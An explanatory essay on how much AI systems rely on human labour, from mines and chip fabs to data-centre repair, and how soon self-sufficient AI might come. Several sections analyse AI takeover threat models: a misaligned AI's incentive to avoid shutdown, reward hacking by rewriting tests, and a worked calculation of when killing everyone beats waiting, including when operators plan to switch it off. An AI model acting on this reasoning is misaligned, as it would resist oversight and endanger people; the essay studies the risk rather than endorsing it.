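# Would Advanced AI Need People? Infrastructure, Human Labour and Living Standards

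## What AI systems now rely on people for

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on physical machines. People mine the materials for those machines and build, power and repair them, within economies that other people organise. The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI systems: mines, chip factories, power, data centres, transport and repair.

How long AI systems will rely on people matters in two cases. In the first, an AI system pursues its own goals, and its reliance on people limits what it could do against their will. In the second, people own and direct the AI, and the worry is what will happen to everyone whose work the owners no longer need to pay for.

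### One request, followed down the stack

A question typed to a chatbot travels by fibre-optic cable to a data centre, a building full of computers that may be on another continent. Submarine cables carry about 99% of international internet traffic, according to Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a 2026 map of the physical supply chain behind AI. Cables on land also need workers. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate between the AI researcher Cotra and the technology journalist Lee, mentions those who climb telephone poles to replace fibre and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it.

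Specialised chips in the data centre run the AI model and produce the answer. *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025), a guide from the data-centre operator Equinix, describes an operations manager who monitors the major equipment and leads several technical teams. Technicians do the daily upkeep, and they are scarce. Digital Realty, another operator, told the trade outlet Fierce Network in August 2026 that no school or industry supplies fully trained technicians, so the company will always have to train them itself (*Data center labor shortage pushes operators to train, poach and automate*). Electricians, pipefitters, welders, labourers and cooling technicians have to finish the building before any of these staff can start work. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks skilled labour with chips and power as a binding constraint on the expansion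 of AI.

The chips give off heat, and a large data centre can use millions of gallons of water a day to carry it away. But most of AI's water footprint comes from the plants that generate its electricity, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). North American data centres alone use more electricity than Germany, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported by Fierce Network. Supplying that electricity takes plant operators, line crews and makers of large transformers, who now have order backlogs of years. The main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 new people into the trade.

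Companies such as Nvidia design the chips that AI systems run on, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones in its factories, or "fabs". Turning a silicon wafer into finished chips can take six months and hundreds of steps. Machines lay down a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the excess, and then repeat the cycle for the next layer. Fabs have automated much of this work but still employ many people. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* lists 83,825 employees at the end of that year: 8,737 managers, 40,477 professionals, 10,207 assistants and 24,404 technicians. A year later TSMC employed more than 90,000. So far, its workforce has grown as demand for AI chips has risen.

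The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on the most advanced chips. ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. One EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. Delivering one to a fab in Oregon took three Boeing 747 cargo planes, 40 freight containers and 20 trucks, according to Intel's *EUV*. At Intel's fab in Ireland, workers spent 20,000 hours preparing for an EUV machine to arrive, and more than 100 ASML staff then helped contractors and Intel's engineers assemble it, according to Engineers Ireland's *Fab news*. The first machine of ASML's newest generation took 250 engineers six months to install, an ASML spokesperson told Bloomberg (Taipei Times, 2024). Later units may well take less time.

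Chipmaking machines still need people after they are installed. ASML's *Customer support* page describes around 10,000 staff who keep the company's machines running in customers' chip factories, where a stoppage can cost thousands of euros a minute. ASML keeps spare parts near the factories and meets more than 99% of requests for them within 24 hours, which requires warehouses, drivers and aircraft as well as engineers.

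AI systems rely on people to extract and process the raw materials for their hardware. Very pure quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, and cobalt comes from Kolwezi in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Less obvious inputs include neon gas from steel mills and an insulating film inside Nvidia's chips that starts as Brazilian sugarcane. In *The Planetary Factory*, the essayist Phil Neel identifies the people who do this work, including equipment operators at bauxite mines in Guinea and Australia, rural migrants in the aluminium smelters of Yunnan, and miners in Kolwezi who dig cobalt by hand to pay off debts.

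Globaia divides the whole AI supply chain into 109 stages across 15 countries, and marks 32 of them as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Nobody has counted the people involved, but Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of them. Timothy B. Lee, who disagrees with her about much else, did not dispute the figure, though he had said earlier in their conversation that he did not know whether the number was millions or hundreds of millions. Counting is difficult partly because it is unclear where to stop, since a miner in Kolwezi also depends on the people who grow food and repair roads.

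### Physical work, tacit knowledge and institutions

Human contributions to the stack fall into three kinds, and machines might take them over at very different speeds.

AI systems rely on people most visibly for physical work, such as digging, wiring, lifting and replacing failed parts. Machines already do much of this work, and the tasks left to people tend to be those that no machine handles well. These tasks are also scattered across many places. In Lee's example, machinery does 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but someone still has to be there to do the last 1%.

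Tacit knowledge is know-how that experienced workers have not written down. In a thought experiment, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which setting keeps a particular machine working properly. Cotra doubts that this would remain an obstacle for AI systems that had trained on such work or could learn it by trial and error.

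There is some evidence that know-how travels with people. Chinese scientists have built a prototype EUV machine despite Western efforts to stop them. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that the builders were former ASML engineers working under false names. They also had parts from older ASML machines, so the case cannot show how much they could have done with their experience alone.

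Some unpublished knowledge is written down, unlike a technician's tacit feel for a machine. Between 2013 and 2025, TSMC registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system. An AI trained on public text would not have them, but one with access to the company's files might.

The human contribution that people most easily overlook is institutions, including law, money, markets and the habits of trust that let strangers do business. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Many of those customers compete with one another, but they give TSMC their designs partly because it promised in 1987 never to compete with them. Courts protect its patents, and banks move its payments. Governments also decide who may buy chipmaking machines. The United States bars China from buying ASML's EUV machines, and Dutch rules restrict some of the less advanced ones, according to a Reuters report that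 Euronext carried in 2026.

The AI stack would be hard to seize by force because it depends on so much cooperation. TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and lithography machines from the Netherlands. *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (Society for Linguistic Anthropology, 2025) reports that many observers therefore think China could hardly take over the company's production even by invading Taiwan. An AI system that seized a chip factory would face a similar difficulty, at least while the suppliers were human and free to refuse.

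### Misaligned AI, takeover and the reason to stay running

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers and users do not want. The fault can be small. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests. An AI takeover is a far more drastic outcome, in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set out a careful version of the argument that leads from misalignment to takeover. He limits it to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He argues that such systems would by default have instrumental reasons to gain and keep power, because it would help them achieve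 whatever other goals they had.

The simplest example is staying switched on. Suppose a system has a goal that will take twenty years, whether curing a disease or filling a warehouse with paperclips. If someone shuts it down in the second year, the remaining eighteen years of work do not happen. A plan that prevents the shutdown therefore serves the system's goal better than one that allows it, and a system that compares plans can work this out without any fear of death. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and protection from having its goals rewritten, because they are useful for nearly any long project.

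The argument has limits. A system whose goal takes a minute to finish has almost no reason to resist being turned off afterwards. Developers could also build a system that puts accepting human correction above its other aims. And if a copy or successor could carry on the project, the original might not need to keep running. The argument establishes only an incentive, which other considerations may outweigh. Carlsmith first put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. He calls these figures subjective and unstable.

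The incentive to stay on also works in people's favour when a system depends on the production stack. Such a system needs staffed power stations and a supply of spare parts, so a misaligned AI with long-term goals would at present have a strong reason not to kill the people who provide them. The strength of that reason depends on how long the stack would run unattended. The reason would disappear with self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain and multiply themselves indefinitely if every person died. Cotra regards self-sufficient AI as a probable precondition for AI wiping out humanity. An AI could take over without being self-sufficient, however, by holding decisive power over people while still relying on their labour, as human rulers always have.

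### Need, benefit and living well

People often run three questions together: whether AI needs people, whether it would benefit from them, and whether people would live well.

AI needs people if the systems it runs on would fail without them, and today they would. AI could also benefit from people without needing them, just as a factory with its own generator may save money by using the public grid. An AI that could replace every human worker and court might still be better off trading with the workers or leaving the courts in place. Whether it would be depends on costs and alternatives, not only on whether machines can do the job.

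Being needed or useful does not guarantee anyone a good life. The electronics industry needs cobalt, and some of the people who dig it in Kolwezi work in debt bondage. Children and pensioners live comfortably in many countries although no employer needs their labour, because families and states provide for them. This holds whether an AI acts for itself or human owners direct it. Voters can elect a government that taxes the owners, but that would do little against a system that nobody controls.

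### Butler's machines

The idea that machines might keep people on as attendants is more than 150 years old. In his 1872 satire *Erewhon*, the English novelist Samuel Butler imagined a country that had destroyed its machinery after reading a treatise on the danger machines posed. His preface traces the subject to his earlier newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines".

The treatise whose closing part appears in Standard Ebooks' *The Machines* compares a steam engine with its driver. It argues that the two differ less than they seem to, because the engine stops without coal and water and the driver stops if his masters withhold food and warmth. It adds that people also depend on machines, since steam power has allowed their numbers to grow and suddenly taking it away would bring anarchy.

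He then reports the views of those who are not worried. They accept that people will become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people, but they expect to be comfortable. They think the machines will need humans to help them reproduce, to feed them and to nurse them when they break down, and will treat such useful servants kindly. They see no cause for anxiety while man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". Their argument depends on that condition, and it assumes that need guarantees benefit and that benefit guarantees a good life. The writer does not try to refute it, but he finds the prospect degrading and asks his country to destroy every mechanical improvement of the previous three hundred years.

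## Could AI systems survive if people were gone?

If everyone who maintains the AI production stack died, the AI systems running on it would eventually stop too. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes from this that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself, and points out that both sides can lose a conflict. The group was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who said in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

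### Why killing everyone might be suicide

The argument is that AI systems depend on people for electricity and chips. People run the power plants that supply the grid, and the plants have many parts that break and need replacing. Chips wear out too. AI Impacts puts the life of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, at about five to seven years. Making new ones takes a worldwide supply chain, with only a few key firms at each step, and tacit knowledge that other organisations have found hard to copy. An AI that killed the people who do this work would therefore destroy the system that keeps it running.

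All of this matters only to an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts concedes that an AI might have none, but such an AI would have less reason to seize power and kill people.

AI Impacts thinks a very capable AI might learn to do everything itself, but says the AI could not be sure of this without practical tests and would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, since people have such hands and still find these skills hard to learn.

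The AI could first practise operating without human help, but AI Impacts expects that people would notice, because an AI that runs its own electric grid or makes its own chips is much easier to detect than one that lies about its goals. The AI might also persuade or enslave skilled people until it had acquired their skills. It would then need workers scattered across many countries to cooperate, which is harder to achieve than getting cooperation from a small group it had picked.

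The answer about rehearsal looks weak. Companies already want machines that can maintain data centres and run factories, because those machines save money. An AI would not have to practise this work in secret if its owners paid for it to learn.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it never treats the problem as one the AI would try to solve, and so misses obvious partial fixes. Several of those fixes concern how long existing equipment would last.

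### How long the power would last

Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run without staff, so the published timelines are guesswork. In a scenario from the Roko Report, a newsletter, cooling systems in data centres start to fail within a week, first in hot places such as Arizona and Singapore, and fossil-fuel plants run out of fuel within a month. The order is plausible even if the dates are unreliable. Coal and gas plants need steady fuel deliveries, while a hydroelectric dam has its energy supply stored behind it.

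People who think an AI could survive without people usually assume that nuclear and hydroelectric plants would run unattended for weeks or months, and that solar panels would work for decades. The claim about solar panels is more likely to be right, because a panel has no moving parts. A nuclear plant has many automatic systems that shut down the reactor when they detect a possible fault, and restarting it takes trained operators.

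They also point out that most demand for electricity would disappear along with the people. An AI that controlled the grid could cut off homes, offices and shops and save the remaining fuel for a few data centres. Fuel that would last a month in normal use could then last far longer. But a sudden fall in demand is dangerous, because supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, and generators disconnect automatically if they differ too much. The AI would need to control the switches beforehand and handle the change well on its first attempt.

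A better plan would be to do without the grid. A data centre with its own dam, or with a large field of solar panels and batteries, would not need power stations elsewhere. One such site might be enough to start from, and the AI could choose the best one in the world. This possibility seriously weakens the AI Impacts argument that the grid needs people, because the argument doesn't show that an AI would need the whole grid.

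Even a small site has pumps, fans, cables and power converters that break. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, an essay by someone who used to support Google's data-centre hardware, argues that most people have no idea how constant the repairs are. The essay proposes, as a warning sign, a fully automated data centre that can keep itself running without the global supply chain. Until one exists, how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power plants need human help is a rough measure of the risk an AI would take by killing the people who provide it.

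One reply to the essay is that redundancy could keep an AI running through a period without maintenance. To last ten years, it could keep many of its disk drives switched off in reserve and store more than three copies of its data. Disks, fans and capacitors tend to fail before silicon chips, which helps the AI because chips are the hardest parts to make.

### How long the chips would last

Alarming figures about AI hardware often count interruptions rather than dead chips. Large training jobs link thousands of GPUs so tightly that one fault can stop them all. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) puts the failure rate for a job of that size at one every 18 minutes. That is about 29,000 failures a year, but the job would lose 29% of its GPUs annually only if each failure destroyed one.

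Many faults clear with a restart. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites records from 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study, of a system with 256 GPUs, restarts could resolve 73%. The difference probably reflects what each study counted as well as the machines themselves.

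Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites an annual failure rate of 9% from a Meta study of its Llama model, and reports two critics' view that AI chips realistically last only two or three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces a similar but poorly sourced claim of "three years at most" to an anonymous investor's post quoting an anonymous Google engineer, apparently from a paid interview. Goedecke counters with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began selling in 2020.

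Estimates of how long chips last differ partly because a company may replace a working chip when a newer one does more with the same electricity. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* describes six years as the emerging standard in company accounts, the middle of AI Impacts' range of five to seven. An AI with no competitors and no new chips to buy would have no reason to retire chips that still worked.

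The best long record of physical failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting failures, analyses 19,319 GPUs that served in it, including replacements. Over nearly seven years, about 22% of them failed, with 1,127 having a first failure of one kind and 3,093 of another. That is an average of roughly 3.5% a year. Cooling made a large difference. On Goedecke's reading of the data, more than 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the cabinets survived three years. Within that part, more than 90% survived six years in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest.

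*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a much more pessimistic figure for the same machine, with Titan's GPUs lasting an average of 2.8 years before failing. It therefore assumes that about 30% of the world's computing stock is lost each year. The 2.8-year average is hard to reconcile with a count in which nearly four-fifths of the GPUs had no recorded failure.

Titan's good survival figures come from a machine that people repaired. In 2016 its GPUs unexpectedly began failing because a small part on their circuit boards was corroding, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains. The operators had to carry out three rounds of rework on the GPUs over the machine's life, according to the original study by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020). An AI that could not fix an unforeseen defect might have lost far more GPUs.

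Old chips can hold up well. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU Nvidia introduced years before the A100, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 with resets. In the other eight, one GPU, two network cards and five ordinary processors failed permanently. Fewer than 1% of the GPUs died, compared with about 16% of the 32 ordinary processors. The team had stress-tested the parts and discarded weak ones beforehand, so the result somewhat overstates how reliable used hardware is.

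Google's experience also suggests that conventional computers may threaten an AI system's operation more than AI chips do. Each of its AI supercomputers depends on thousands of conventional host computers, each controlling four AI chips. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, call these hosts the main obstacle to keeping the system available. An AI alone on Earth could salvage ordinary processors from offices and homes, but only if it had machines to collect and install them.

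*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If each failure affected a different machine and nobody fixed them, between a fifth and nearly half of the machines would be out of service within a year.

Ageing chips can also keep running but give wrong answers, which would be a serious problem for an AI that runs on them. Meta traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to just seven computers, and some of the investigations took its engineers days. But this is mostly diagnostic work done in software, and an AI able to kill everyone could probably do it.

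### One million chips with nobody to replace them

Suppose an AI starts with 1,000,000 working chips and 10% of those still working fail each year. After one year 900,000 are left, after two years 810,000, and after *t* years 1,000,000 × 0.9^*t*. About 349,000 remain after ten years and 122,000 after twenty. The number that fail gets smaller each year because fewer working chips are left.

The result depends heavily on the failure rate:

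| Share of surviving chips that fail each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 904,000 | 818,000 |
| 4% | 665,000 | 442,000 |
| 10% | 349,000 | 122,000 |
| 30% | 28,000 | 800 |

The 1% row is close to what Cao and colleagues saw in their GPUs. The 4% row is near the average for Titan and matches the estimate of permanent failures in *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a set of anonymous notes written to work out how fast an orbital data centre, where nobody can swap parts, would decay. The 10% row is a little worse than the figure reported from Meta, and the 30% row follows *GATE*.

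The failure rate of real hardware changes over time, although it is convenient to assume a constant one. Engineers describe this change with a "bathtub curve", as *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023) explains. Many parts with manufacturing defects fail early. Failures then occur randomly at a steady rate for a long period, until the rate rises as the surviving parts wear out.

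The long tail in the example would disappear if chips wore out at a fixed age. If every chip worked for exactly six years, all 1,000,000 would be running in year five and none in year seven. If instead 10% of the remaining chips failed each year until year 15, when the rest wore out, the AI would still have 349,000 chips after ten years but would lose its last 206,000 within a short time. So "GPUs last five to seven years" could mean that an AI faces either a firm deadline or a slow decline, and AI Impacts does not say which.

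An AI could make its chips last longer by running them cool and slow, or by leaving most of them switched off. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how transistors and the wires between them degrade, and finds that heat, high voltage and heavy use all speed this up. If each chip works for six years, a stock of 1,000,000 could in principle keep 100,000 running for sixty years, though parts can corrode in storage. The paper also finds that ageing gets worse as transistors shrink, so the newest chips may not last as well as Titan's did.

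### Whether an AI could rebuild in time

An AI might not need many chips. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that a fairly modest site, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of AI systems. Sixteen of the second-hand cluster's V100s, at about $60 each, were enough to run a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. At that rate, even the 122,000 chips left after twenty years in the 10% case could run more than 7,000 copies if they were no better than V100s. A system able to rebuild an industrial economy might be much larger than that Llama model, but its chips would probably also be better than V100s.

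The AI Impacts argument is hardest to rebut on the making of new chips. The supply chain has dozens of chokepoints, including ASML's chip-printing machines, and Cao and colleagues note that buyers already face long delays because so few firms design and make advanced GPUs. If everyone were dead, suppliers could no longer refuse to cooperate, but AI systems also couldn't ask them how their equipment worked.

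An AI could avoid one of the worst bottlenecks by settling for chips like the V100, which came from an older manufacturing process that did not need the most advanced printing machines. It would still need pure silicon, specialised chemicals, working factories and a way to move materials between continents. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the AI Impacts post, titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, suggests that an AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or have years to learn repair from the industry it inherited. The commenter also doubts that any human know-how would remain out of reach for an AI that knew people had once had it and could see and handle things as well as they could.

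It seems plausible that AI systems could acquire the know-how given enough time, since people did so by trial and error, but they would have to do it before the equipment decays. If Timothy B. Lee is right that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories without their staff, an AI with chips failing at 4% a year might learn enough in time, but one whose chips all wore out in year seven would have to work several times faster than people could.

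An AI might be able to release a deadly disease long before it could run a chip factory, because the two take different skills. Another commenter objects that an AI able to kill everyone at once must already have secured its independence. The objection does apply to an AI that plans well, because it would see the problem coming and prepare for it.

A planning AI might kill everyone without being certain of success if it thought that waiting was riskier. If survival is all that counts, striking now makes sense when the chance that it could rebuild in time after killing everyone (*p*) is greater than the chance that, if it waited, it would become self-sufficient before people shut it down or built a rival (*q*). To use invented numbers, an AI with a 40% chance of rebuilding would do better to wait if nobody suspected it and *q* was 90%. If its operators had discovered its plan and were about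 to switch it off, *q* might fall to 10%, and the same AI would do better to strike.

AI Impacts gives good reasons to think that *p* is low for today's systems, but says much less about *q*. Its claim that relying on untested skills would put the AI's future at unacceptable risk assumes that waiting is safer. An AI that could take power without killing anyone would have a better option than either waiting or killing everyone, because it would remove the threat of shutdown and keep the workforce.

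### What the argument rules out

The argument works against one scenario, in which an AI suddenly kills everyone even though it still depends on people, has long-term goals and is under no immediate threat. Such an AI would lose a working supply chain, be left with a shrinking stock of parts, and gain little by hurrying. The equipment could well last longer than AI Impacts' five to seven years, but the AI would still be better off keeping its repair crews until it could replace them.

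An AI's need for human labour does not protect people from an AI that waits. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AI systems mostly behave themselves while their numbers and their role in the economy grow, and turn on people only once they can win. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought an earlier version of the argument from hardware repairs was a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". Each job that a machine takes over in a power station or chip factory weakens the AI's reason to keep people alive, so how long the protection lasts depends on how soon robots can do the rest.

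Some AI systems might also kill people even if they could not survive without them. One might be pursuing a badly specified goal that it could achieve without surviving. Another might aim to survive but fail to plan ahead. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines a system that can seize data centres and power supplies but fails to consider who maintains them. When it later calls for maintenance, nobody is left to do the work.

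## Self-sufficient AI and how soon it could come

An AI that plans ahead would keep its human repair crews until it could manage without them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, defined that point in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She wanted a milestone less open to argument than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

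Cotra's test is whether, if everyone died, AI systems could start with the chips, factories, power plants and robots already in place and keep multiplying until they ran into physical limits.

To multiply, the AI systems could start by making their code more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would have to run and expand the whole production chain, from quartz mines to power stations. Later they would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with their own pollution, and protection from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly could not do all this.

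An AI could have all these skills and still fail the test. Suppose power companies kept using human crews even though robots could do the work. If everyone then died, the AI would have to build and install the robots before the grid failed. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on where people have already put machines to work, as well as on the AI's abilities.

Cotra thinks that once AI can handle every step of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers will race to automate. She expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay them by no more than a couple of years. If some suppliers moved slowly, an AI company could take over their work. This seems more convincing for chip designers and data-centre operators than for mines and electricity networks, which are subject to many different governments.

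### How much a sector needs people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later set out a scale for how much any sector of the economy still needs people, based on what would happen to the sector's output if all the people left.

| Stage | Output if all the people left |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Stops completely |
| Adequacy | Falls catastrophically, but not to zero |
| Parity | Falls by less than it would if the AI systems left instead |
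| Supremacy | Rises |

Farming has not reached adequacy. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall to zero because the machines would stand idle. Chess is past supremacy, since a human partner now only adds delay and expense to a computer's play. Cotra applies the scale to two sectors that she thinks will determine how fast the rest move along it: AI research and the whole AI production stack.

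Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, but falls short if production cannot replace what wears out. In a stock of a million chips, for example, a tenth might fail each year. A factory that made 10,000 chips a year without people would be adequate on Cotra's scale, but the stock would shrink towards 100,000, the size at which new chips match failures.

Adequacy will also be hard to observe. Cotra points out that nobody would hand a research programme to AI as soon as it could barely cope. Power station owners likewise have no reason to send all their staff home to test whether AI could manage without them.

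Cotra therefore proposes a weaker measure, the number of people an AI population still needs. She guesses that it is tens of millions today. She wants someone to map the whole stack, work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track the figure over time. In her debate with Lee, she says it matters a lot whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. It also matters how skilled those people have to be, since an AI might be able to direct untrained workers through cameras and earpieces.

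If demand for chips keeps growing as it has at TSMC, the number of people making them could rise even while machines take over a larger share of the work. A fall in the number of people per chip would still show progress towards self-sufficiency.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts in the debate, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in 2026. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January article she wrote that it might arrive within five. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

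Some of Cotra's other dates are earlier than "within ten years" might suggest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Adequacy has to come before parity, so she presumably expects bare self-sufficiency by then. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, gives late 2034 for a similar milestone that also includes the ability to win wars, though he describes his figures as unstable.

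Cotra expects AI research to be automated first, and the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would then mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough bodies by then.

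Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots that looked nearly ready. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around an American university. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back more than any missing invention. He draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

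In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra has since scored ten predictions she made in January and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% sooner than she had forecast. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics but still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She did not automatically shorten her longer-term forecasts, partly because tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. None of the ten predictions involved a robot, so the result is weak evidence against Lee's argument.

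### Hands, touch and control

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra is inclined to blame their control software. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many joints and touch sensors, and picking up a fragile object takes exactly the right force. Dancing is easier for a robot than it looks because it is largely a matter of physics.

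Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that sensors cannot yet record the touch signals that guide a human hand. If so, developers lack the data to train robots in the same skill. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot might manage with different senses, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers as well as cameras.

Machines under human control give some support to Cotra's view. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work when a good mind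 controls them. But Binder also says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so these cases don't show that such hands would be quick or cheap.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September 2026, provided more direct evidence. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five iterations the painting was remarkably good. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on several such experiments, says the arm cost about $150. In another of these experiments, Astra watched a video of a person doing an unfamiliar task and then did it with a robot arm on the first attempt.

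In the same report, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, which Huxiu attributes to weak control of contact and force. Astra also relied on separate software to turn its instructions into joint movements. When it tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, it could not respond fast enough and the run lasted five seconds.

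Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a harder test called Ember-0, which the robotics company XDOF runs on two-armed robots. Its 16 tasks, each attempted 30 times, cover tool use, cooperation between the arms and handling soft objects. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt, a task earlier models had failed in all 143 valid trials. XDOF expects models to reach the top of the test's scale soon.

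Success on one benchmark doubled in two months with a new model, which suggests that most of the gain came from better control rather than better arms, as Cotra's view predicts. But the robot still fails in more than half its attempts. That is far below the 99% at which Waymo's hardest work began, and too unreliable for running a power station. The puzzle piece example also leaves open Lee's concern about touch, since a model without force sensors may be unable to learn what it needs by watching.

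Lee says that very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, even if someone had to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs. His objection about durability is therefore more serious than his objection about hands.

### Output, price and working life

Humanoid robot shipments are growing rapidly. The market research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 in all of 2025. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which means annual shipments have been doubling roughly every seven months.

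Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots in the first half of 2026 (GDN Online, 2026), fewer than Counterpoint's figure of over 22,000. Both firms found growth of about threefold or more in a year. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the robots in Smart Analytics Global's count.

Most of these machines do not replace workers. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that more than 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and recording training data. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, together roughly 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. TechNode (2026), which uses the lower count, says that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments. The figures may differ partly because the sources label uses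 differently, since a robot hired to perform in a shopping centre can count as either entertainment or a commercial application.

Humanoid robots have fallen in price enough that replacing workers with them would be attractive if the robots could do the work. Binder puts the price of a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree at about $13,500, and cites a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-sized one. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

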